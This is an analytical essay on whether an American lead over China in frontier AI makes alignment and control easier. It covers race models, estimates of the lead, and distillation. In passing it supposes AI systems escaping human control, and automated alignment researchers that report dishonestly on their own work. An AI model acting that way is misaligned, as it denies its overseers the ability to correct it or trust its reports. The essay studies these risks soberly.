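# Whether a democratic lead in AI makes alignment and control easier

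## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A handful of American companies build the leading frontier AI models, which are the most capable AI systems at a given time, and Chinese companies build their nearest competitors. Since 2024, the heads of some of those American companies and a number of researchers around them have argued that a democracy has to stay ahead. Much of their argument is about prosperity and military power, so it is easy to overlook the safety claim they usually make as well. They claim that people are more likely to understand advanced AI, keep control of it and give it the right aims if a democracy builds it first.

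*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. *Control* means that people can still direct, correct and stop an AI system, whatever its aims. A badly aligned system can still be under control, since people may well be able to switch it off if they notice the problem in time. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can correct or stop them.

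Ordinary engineering does not provide alignment or control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said developers grow these models more than they build them. They feed data and computing power to a fairly simple algorithm, and the models develop abilities that nobody programmed. Engineers can sometimes prove that a piece of conventional code will never do a certain thing. They can't prove this about a model, and they may not learn what it can do until a million people are using it. *Interpretability* research tries to make a model's inner workings understandable, so that developers don't have to judge it by its behavior alone. By Amodei's account, Anthropic paid for a team to do this for about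 four years before the work had any commercial value.

A powerful AI system can do harm because the people who control it have bad aims, or because nobody controls it. A surveillance network that reliably finds dissidents does exactly what its operators want, and the trouble lies in what they want. Loss of control is more like a loaded truck whose brakes have failed on a hill, where it makes no difference to the people at the bottom who owns the truck.

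A *lead* is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. A country can have a large lead even when its own companies are about equally advanced.

### The claim from 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on aligning AI more capable than people, released the book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the chapter is about war. Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground campaign lasted 100 hours and, by his figures, killed 292 coalition troops and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis, an outcome he credits to that lead.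 He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or perhaps even months, could be as decisive.

His claim about safety rests on that military premise. He argues that if a lead of months is decisive, two countries running close together will not dare to pause, and a treaty between them will not hold because either could break it in secret and pull ahead for good. The remaining option is for an alliance of democracies to hold a comfortable lead. It could use part of that lead for alignment work, then bring everyone else into a regime of safety norms. He calls this "the main—perhaps the only—hope". He acknowledges, however, that if superintelligence is that decisive, a country about to lose has strong reasons to strike first.

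Seven weeks later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published a milder version in the *Washington Post*. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as saying that either the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits or authoritarian governments use it to entrench and expand their power, and that "there is no third option". *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (Axios, 2024) lists the four tasks he set as protecting AI companies from hackers, building data centers and power plants, settling the rules for exports and foreign investment, and creating a global body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, which oversees internet domain names.

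Altman's op-ed, as reported, contains little about whether a model does what its makers intend. "Security" here means stopping thieves from copying a model. Ma reports a general claim that the world can make the most of AI's benefits and keep its risks low only if the democratic vision prevails, but neither news account explains how that would keep risks low. The global body comes closest to a mechanism. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that urged Congress to require safe AI, objected on the day of publication. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient by themselves.

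In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gave the idea a name, the "entente strategy." A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. Once it had an advantage, even a temporary one, it would use military superiority to pressure its adversaries and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they found it better to stop competing and accept the bargain. Amodei gave two reasons for the strategy, neither of them about alignment. Authoritarian states might otherwise overpower democracies, and they would use AI to abuse their own citizens. He also saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favor democracy or peace, so he thought people would have to fight for that outcome. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, noted that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute,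 also used the word "entente." Tegmark rejected the strategy as contrary to America's own security interests.

The most complete statement of the claim is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May 2026 that describes two imagined futures. Anthropic considers compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models, the most important input, and the United States and its allies have far more of it than China. Chinese developers stay close by using smuggled chips, data centers abroad, and distillation, which copies part of a leader's progress by training one model on the outputs of another. Democracies could be one to two years ahead by 2028 if Washington closes these routes, but the two sides would be roughly level if it does not.

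Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts, which are the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political resilience. Safety is not one of the fronts, nor is it one of the three recommendations, which are to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. Anthropic does argue that a lead would make safety easier, for several reasons. It says only that a close race "could" make safety work harder, because companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments might hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind. It also argues that the political system that produces the most advanced AI shapes the rules for it, and that those rules help determine whether the AI is safe. Finally, it claims that talks with China about safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead,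 but gives no example.

### Three arguments in one

Those reasons are separate arguments that need different evidence. The *time argument* is that a developer well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down for safety. The *institutions argument* is that a free press, courts, elections and public rules make AI developers more careful. Part of this argument concerns who writes the rules the rest of the world ends up using. The *leverage argument* is that the leading country can persuade or press its rivals to adopt safety measures.

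The time argument applies to whichever country leads, democratic or not. If a Chinese company were two years ahead, it too could delay a release or move computing power from making its models stronger to making them safer, and the American companies chasing it would feel the pressure that Anthropic attributes to a close race. Aschenbrenner's contrast between a two-year lead and a two-month one likewise depends on the size of the lead, not on which country holds it. Anyone who prefers a democratic lead for the sake of safety must also argue that a democracy would be more likely to use the extra time well. That may be true, but it is the institutions argument, and it needs its own support.

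The form of government does matter in the argument from institutions, and advocates appeal to it in different ways. Ma quotes Altman crediting the American political system with having freed companies and academics to innovate. That would explain why a democracy is ahead, but it is not evidence that its companies are careful. Aschenbrenner defends free societies because he does not know what the right values are and trusts experiment and error correction to find them. This is a serious argument against letting any one party fix the future permanently. But it applies to alignment only if the same habits of open criticism reach inside the companies that train the models, and he does not show that they do.

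Amodei later made the institutions argument more specific in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable. A coalition of democracies would then coordinate such rules across borders and admit new members as they met its standards. These measures are a way democratic government could make AI safer, but the first of them is a law that Amodei was asking for, so the argument in this form rests partly on what democracies might do.

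A dictatorship could have leverage, just as it could have time. Using leverage for safety requires a leader that wants safety and has something worth offering or withholding. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear weapons. The United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime ultimately backed by American military power. He would offer China a similar deal once it was clear that the United States would decisively win. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects the competition to continue, so on its account leverage has to work during the competition. That is harder to rely on, because a rival that still hopes to catch up has less reason to accept the leader's terms.

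At the CFR event, Amodei himself gave a different account of what might bring China to cooperate. He supported dialogue but was not especially optimistic about it, since both sides were racing for a technology of enormous economic and military value. He thought strong evidence that loss of control was imminent might change this, because that danger would threaten all of humanity. A large American lead and strong evidence of danger could both help, but the lead calls for tighter export controls, while the evidence calls for research whose results Chinese scientists and officials would believe.

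The arguments are hard to separate in the texts. Anthropic describes a lead as "critical breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms, which combines the argument about time with the one about institutions. Its passage on the dangers of a close race includes figures on how few Chinese developers publish safety tests, although these are more relevant to how companies in the two countries behave than to time pressure.

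### Who controls AI, and whether anyone does

Amodei often describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the Council on Foreign Relations, he imagined ten million such geniuses set down in Antarctica and asked whether an existing country owned them and had them doing its bidding, whether individuals could misuse them, and what the geniuses themselves intended. The first two questions are about who controls AI and assume that it obeys somebody, while the last is about whether anyone controls it. Amodei did not think it safe to assume that AI systems would do exactly what their designers or users wanted.

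Most of the dangers described in detail are of the first kind, which concerns who controls AI. Aschenbrenner's dictator has robotic police who are "perfectly obedient". Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition and biometric data for repression, and says more capable systems could do the same work more cheaply. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* ranked those he most feared might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies fourth.

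A democratic lead directly addresses the worry that a repressive government will command the strongest AI, because it keeps that government behind, whatever its drawbacks. It does nothing directly about an AI that obeys no one. To conclude that a democratic lead also lowers the chance of losing control, one needs at least one of the three arguments to hold, and the damning record of repression in Xinjiang is not evidence for any of them. Success at alignment makes loss of control less likely everywhere, but it also gives a repressive government a more dependable tool.

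In his own policy essay, Amodei mostly discusses loss of control separately from a coalition of democracies. The first section, on domestic regulation, covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the fifth, he argues for the coalition mainly on the grounds of military power and resistance to repression, and coordinating on AI's risks is one of six items.

### Why "a democracy" means the United States

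The texts refer to democracies, allies and the free world, but the country that would hold the lead is nearly always the United States. Aschenbrenner writes that "the United States must win." This is mostly because the leading AI companies are there. Amodei said in early 2025 that the three to five companies able to produce frontier models were all American until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, every company at the frontier is based in the United States. Other democracies matter a good deal as suppliers. Anthropic names Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as homes of the firms that, together with American ones, make advanced chips possible.

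The authoritarian rival in this claim is mainly China. Altman also mentioned Russia, but Anthropic concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party because China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build frontier AI.

This narrows the institutions argument considerably. Good regulation in Europe or a free press in Japan does little to support the argument unless it affects what American companies do. The argument has to hold for the American courts, agencies and laws in place while those companies are building the systems.

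### What the speakers stand to gain

The people who make the claim also sell AI or invest in it. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* notes that the friendly states Altman wants to export American AI to are also potential customers for OpenAI. He also asked Washington to help build data centers and power plants, which companies like his need. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* saw a political interest too, finding an undertone in Altman's 2024 article that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

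Anthropic gains from different policies. Tighter chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its models from copying. The Next Web calls Anthropic's position both a safety argument and a competitive one, and contrasts a company that would withhold chips with one that would spread models. That overstates the contrast, since Anthropic also asks Washington to promote American AI abroad. A course page at Aalborg University records that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and that he then founded an AI-focused investment fund managing more than $1.5 billion. Such a fund stands to profit if AI advances as quickly as he predicts.

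None of this shows that the claim is false, and some of the speakers' proposals would disadvantage them. Amodei's testing law would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, though it would also bind every frontier rival. He also admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to list AI companies among those who might seize power. The speakers' interests are clearer in the remedies they propose. Altman's call for more infrastructure would help OpenAI, and Anthropic's call for tighter chip controls would help Anthropic, whether or not a democratic lead makes AI safer.

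## How would a lead give developers time to make AI safe?

Suppose an American company is about to finish a model that no foreign rival can match for another two years, and some of the test results worry its engineers. The company could hold the model back for six months to find out what went wrong and train it again, and it would still release the model eighteen months ahead. If the nearest rival were only two months behind, the same delay would leave the company four months behind. In its simplest form, the time argument is that a developer with a long lead loses little by delaying, so it can test for longer and spend more on alignment before it builds the next model.

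In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that a developer could "cash in" parts of a lead to make its AI safer. It could stop, perhaps for six months, until it was more confident in its systems, or it could keep going and move a large share of its compute from making models stronger to aligning them. He expects the need to arise in the middle of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and make years of progress in months. With a two-month lead, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety", because American developers would rush through that period for fear that China was doing the same.

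His military premise, though, implies that a government would be reluctant to give up this time, because it would believe that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. To give up six months of a twenty-four-month lead, it would have to think that eighteen months protected it about as well. That is believable when the lead is long, but much less so when it is short. So a lead half as long could well result in less than half as much caution.

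Anthropic makes a more modest case, warning only that a neck-and-neck race could push companies and governments to neglect safety. A long lead would relieve some of that pressure but would not commit anyone to slowing down. An American company under less pressure might test its models for longer, or it might carry on as before. The summary of Anthropic's paper does not list slower development at home among the benefits of a long lead.

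Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note on whether the West should merge its leading projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. It suggests that speeding up American development now could reduce racing later, because a bigger lead leaves more time to pause. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in safety practices and regulation. If this is right, a country could lose more safety while building its lead than it later gains from the extra time.

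### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions lower a team's score, which is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is then a success with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise there is a disaster.

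A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, which ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the first team and the second Δ. The leader has chosen some level of safety, s, and the second team has to decide whether to challenge it. If the second team stands aside, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own safety must fall to just under s − Δ. That is also roughly its expected payoff, since its own success is worth 1. Challenging therefore pays when

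s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety level as far as Δ/e, the gap between the teams divided by their enmity. Above that level, the second team has a reason to gamble, and the leader has to cut its precautions or lose. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, a leader that held its safety at 0.5 could lose to a second team with a safety level just under 0.4. The second team would take that risk because it would have almost a 40 percent chance of a successful AI of its own, and it gains nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. With a gap of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

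| Gap between first and second team | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

In this model, every team would choose full safety if it had no rivals. The danger comes entirely from the second team's willingness to take risks, so that team's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. A leader that frightened its rival would have less room for caution, even with the same lead.

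The gap is measured in units of capability rather than months, and one unit is the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take a year, a two-month lead is roughly a gap of about 0.17, and a two-year lead is roughly a gap of 2, which is more than enough for complete safety even at an enmity of 1. But if full precautions take ten years, the two-year lead is a gap of only about 0.2. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, so we can't say whether a given lead is long enough.

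### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

In the model, the gap between teams depends on chance, because each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking, which makes the race safer. When the maximum is close to 0, skimping on safety is nearly the only way to win, so the teams take no precautions.

If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average chance of disaster of 67 percent for two teams that know each other's capabilities. With five teams the chance is 83 percent, because the second team is usually closer to the first in a larger field. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to 42 percent. The paper therefore recommends building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The teams might also agree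 to take more precautions than any would choose alone.

The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Two such teams, with the same maximum capability and the same enmity of 1, would each set their safety at 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Knowledge makes a leader that is far ahead safer, because it can be careful and still win. But it makes a leader that is barely ahead less careful, and narrow gaps are more common than wide ones. With these numbers, knowing the gap makes the winner safer only when the gap exceeds 0.5, which happens in one race out of four.

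In a middle case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then have a reason to take risks. If capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

These results come from assumptions, some of them strong, and not from data. The teams choose their precautions once and learn nothing along the way, and full precautions guarantee safety. The model does show that the time argument is coherent and that, under those assumptions, a large enough lead removes the danger completely. It also shows that a small lead does little good when the rival badly wants to win, which makes it harder to defend every lead, however small, on safety grounds.

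### Knowing about the lead, and wanting to use it

A developer that wants to use its lead for safety has to know roughly how large the lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that two sides may disagree about which of them is stronger. A cautious government would probably plan for the shortest lead it considered plausible. If its experts thought the lead was between three months and a year, authorizing a six-month delay would be risky. Secrecy makes this uncertainty worse, although ignorance is a benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They concede that secrecy could also hinder trust, and therefore agreements between the teams.

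The lead also has to last through any delay. Aschenbrenner imagines a team that has ambiguous measurements of alignment and is considering delaying its next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model's weights (its trained parameters) and begun its own intelligence explosion. The lead that made a delay seem acceptable is gone. Forethought makes the same point more generally, arguing that the American lead is effectively smaller than it looks because China might steal the weights. A country that stays ahead in research but neglects security may have much less time for safety work than it thinks.

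The leader must also want to spend the time on safety. The model assumes this, but there is some reason to doubt it. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, and use it to align more powerful systems. It committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured to the team responsible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded this team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the commitment. Pressure from a close Chinese rival does not obviously explain this, since *Situational Awareness* judged in the same year that Chinese models were at best level with those of America's second-tier laboratories. The case suggests that a lead over China is not enough by itself, though one case does not prove that a longer lead would be wasted.

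Politics could also make it hard to use a lead to slow down. Forethought suggests that if the United States merged its AI projects to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time might become harder even with a bigger lead, because arguing for the merger would have reinforced the idea that the country was in a race. After years of telling voters and legislators that every month mattered, the government would have to justify a six-month delay.

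### Rivals at home

A country can have a large lead in AI even when its top company has a small one. In the model, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second team, whichever country that team is in. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 and a Chinese company has 0.10. The United States is 0.85 ahead of China, but the first American company is only 0.05 ahead of the second. At an enmity of 1, the leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 percent. If the two American companies merged, or reliably acted as one, their gap over the Chinese company would be at least 0.85 and the chance of disaster would fall to 15 percent or less.

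American companies may mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to China. Armstrong and colleagues mention letting enmity vary between teams as a possible refinement but don't work it out. We can still apply the same calculation to each rival in turn. If the enmity between the two American companies is only 0.1, the domestic rival limits the leader to a safety level of 0.5. The Chinese company, at an enmity of 1, would limit it to 0.85, and the leader has to keep to the lower of the two limits. The national lead would set the limit only if the enmity between the American companies were below about 0.06, which would make them almost indifferent to which of them won. That is unlikely for companies that compete for the same customers, investors and researchers.

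A country's lead in AI can be much longer than the lead of any one of its companies, and the companies decide whether to slow down. Suppose three American companies are within weeks of each other and two years ahead of everyone else. If all three paused for six months, the United States would still be well ahead, but a company that paused alone would drop from first place to third.

Aschenbrenner accepts that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to use some of the lead for safety, and that at least some of them would otherwise disregard safety. He doubts that regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He proposes a government-led project that brings the leading laboratories together under one chain of command, though he admits he is not confident it would be competent.

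Forethought is less convinced that a merger is necessary. Its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. A merger would remove most of the racing between Western companies, but teams inside the project might still compete, and China might respond by speeding up. Government rules could reduce the pressure without a merger. Competition can also make companies safer, since they may scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Customers soon notice a model that makes mistakes, but they have hardly any way to tell how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tested.

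Rules seem the more practical solution. A law like the testing requirement that Amodei has proposed would apply to every American frontier company, so no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying it. A long lead over China makes such a law less of a disadvantage to the country, but the time argument still depends on a government that passes and enforces such laws, and therefore on the institutions argument.

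### Whether more time makes AI safer

Even a leader with plenty of time, good intentions and no rivals at home needs to know how to use that time. In the model, a leader can turn extra time into safety. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that argues against racing for a lead, says this isn't possible at present. It argues that modern techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that superintelligence leaves no room for the trial and error people would normally use to solve such a problem. The page contrasts this with Chernobyl, where operators neglected the safety manuals but scientists understood the reactor well in theory, whereas AI engineers have no comparable theory.

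This objection is a strong argument against the idea that having good people in the lead is enough, but a weaker one against the value of time, since a missing science is normally a reason to want more time. It does mean that the lead would need to be longer. If the missing understanding would take decades to develop, a lead of one or two years would not be enough, and the outcome would be the same as with a shorter lead.

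A different objection is that time without new models does little to help alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it as part of the case for racing, which they go on to reject. Progress in alignment may depend mostly on progress in frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and because capable systems could do part of the research themselves. It is often hard to tell whether a result about a weak model will hold for a stronger one. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI before it, has plans that rely on future AI to improve or even replace human oversight. If all this is right, slowing frontier development also slows alignment research, and a leader that pauses may gain very little.

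The first reason, that researchers need frontier models to study, justifies building those models at some point but not hurrying from each one to the next. A company that pauses still has its newest model, which is more capable than any it has studied before, and its researchers get longer to examine it before they have to deal with its successor. Hurrying would make sense for this reason only if they had already learned most of what they could from the current model.

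Some useful research does not need the newest model. The *Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness describes an experiment by Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI on how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They had a small model supervise a larger one, as if GPT-2 had to train GPT-4. The larger model's behavior closed only part of the gap between the two. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic likewise began with simple mechanisms in very small models. Neither example shows that the methods will work on superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner worries that fully reverse-engineering superhuman systems may be intractable.

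People disagree most about how far such results carry over. One person Tom Reed interviewed on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. He expects a significant change when models become better than their human supervisors, and existing experiments stop being informative at that point. This could mean that researchers can learn only a limited amount from today's models. He still wants AI progress to slow down now. When an experiment on capabilities fails, he says, the result is a weak model and developers try again, whereas a sufficiently serious failure of alignment may be irreversible. On that view, researchers cannot simply build the stronger system and learn from what goes wrong.

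AI systems that help with alignment research could change how much developers get done in each month of a lead. Aschenbrenner thinks people have no chance of aligning vastly superhuman AI directly. He wants them to align only somewhat superhuman systems, then use millions of copies as researchers to work out how to align more capable ones. But he sees two problems. If developers aren't sure these systems are aligned, they can't be sure the systems report honestly on alignment. Automated alignment research may also fall behind automated capabilities research, because it has fewer trustworthy measures of success and because an international race would push developers to put capabilities first. A lead could help with both problems by letting a company give more of its compute to alignment and giving human researchers time to check the results. Checking is likely to be the slowest step when AI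 researchers produce years' worth of research in months.

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the difficulty of judging an AI's research affects other fields besides alignment. It can also slow automated work on capabilities, and companies have good commercial reasons to solve it because it blocks so much profitable automation. But in an intelligence explosion, the broad automation of science may come too late, after the time that alignment research needed has passed. Waiting for better AI assistants is therefore reasonable only if developers still have time to use them when they arrive.

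How much a pause helps therefore depends heavily on when it comes. A developer that stops long before AI can contribute much to research gains time to study its models, but they may be poor guides to later ones. If it waits until its systems are far more capable than their supervisors, it may no longer be able to correct a mistake. According to Forethought, the crucial period is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and work on safety and governance is particularly valuable. A leader that accepted this would save its lead for that period instead of using it evenly throughout development.

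Saving a lead for the dangerous period is risky. The lead has to last until then, when each month of it may also be most valuable to the armed forces and the company's investors. The developer must also recognize when the period has begun. In the *Superalignment* chapter, Aschenbrenner expects the measurements at that stage to look fine on the surface, with a few warning signs and hardly anyone who understands what is going on.

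## How long is the American lead, and how much of it could be spent on safety?

*Pacing* means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Amodei called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that democracies could slow down by about as much as they led, because slowing by more would let Chinese projects that weren't pacing pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, which none of them could answer clearly. The current size of the lead is easier to estimate, although people who give it in months don't all mean the same thing.

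### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch gets this figure, the one most people quote, by combining each model's results on many tests into one score and comparing when American and Chinese models reached similar scores.

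Each score has a wide margin of error. Epoch gives 152.0 to GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and 144.6 to DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out ten days earlier. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the American model was very probably ahead, but the gap could be anywhere from 1.6 to 16 points.

American models were about as good seven months ago as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap and contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. A government considering a slowdown needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap, which depends on how quickly China's compute and talent grow. The two gaps are equal only if Chinese companies repeat American progress at the same speed.

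Epoch also dates models by their public release. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months for this, a personal estimate, which makes the true lead about nine months. Some adjustment is surely right when considering safety, since an unreleased model can already be dangerous to the people running it.

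Other estimates cover only cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, four to seven months behind the frontier. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* gives a similar figure for Kimi K3, which was probably both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model at the time. A joint American and British government assessment concluded that it was closer to six months behind the best American models in cyber capabilities, although its developer, Moonshot, claimed that it was comparable to them. Tests of open-weight models may become a worse guide to Chinese capabilities because, as Anthropic notes, Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

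Anthropic hopes the American lead will be 12 to 24 months in 2028. For now, it says only that American models are at least several months ahead.

Impressions of the gap change faster than average estimates of it. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had impressed Silicon Valley by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Some months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Most estimates of the current lead fall between three and nine months, partly because several of the people giving them start from Epoch's.

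### How followers keep up

Seven months is a short lead for a country with many times its rival's compute. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind, and calls everything they gain this way "drafting".

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the best-documented way for followers to copy leaders. Frontier developers have no better model to copy, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, this now takes more than half of American developers' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation lets a follower skip much of that computation. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from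 its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed what an American model can do, others in China can distill from that developer instead.

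Waiting also makes inputs cheaper. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can score. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Ideas also spread through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Just knowing that something can be done probably helps a good deal.

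American rules stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but for a long time they did not stop those companies from renting them abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 servers they had rented there. They carried their training data on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The article forecasts that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

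American companies and officials have started to close these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centers that rent out chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. The publication thinks the gap could grow to nine months. But ChinaTalk describes a gray market in China that resells access to Claude, and notes that a coding model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A follower can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards.

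Chinese AI is more than a copy of American AI. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese companies with leading the world in research on making models efficient, and describes how ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet, he thought that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's account of what three Chinese developers had done with Claude and found the likely effect very mixed. It argues that most distillation is fairly benign work on cleaning up existing data. How much copying contributes to Chinese progress greatly affects how much of the American lead would be lost by pacing.

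### From compute to months

The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the American lead at about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch measures. According to ChinaTalk, IFP reasons that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

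Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so the advantage amounts to four doublings of compute. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

By the same rule, the 6.5 months gained from distillation equal two doublings of compute, or four times as much. 80,000 Hours likewise describes the benefit as giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

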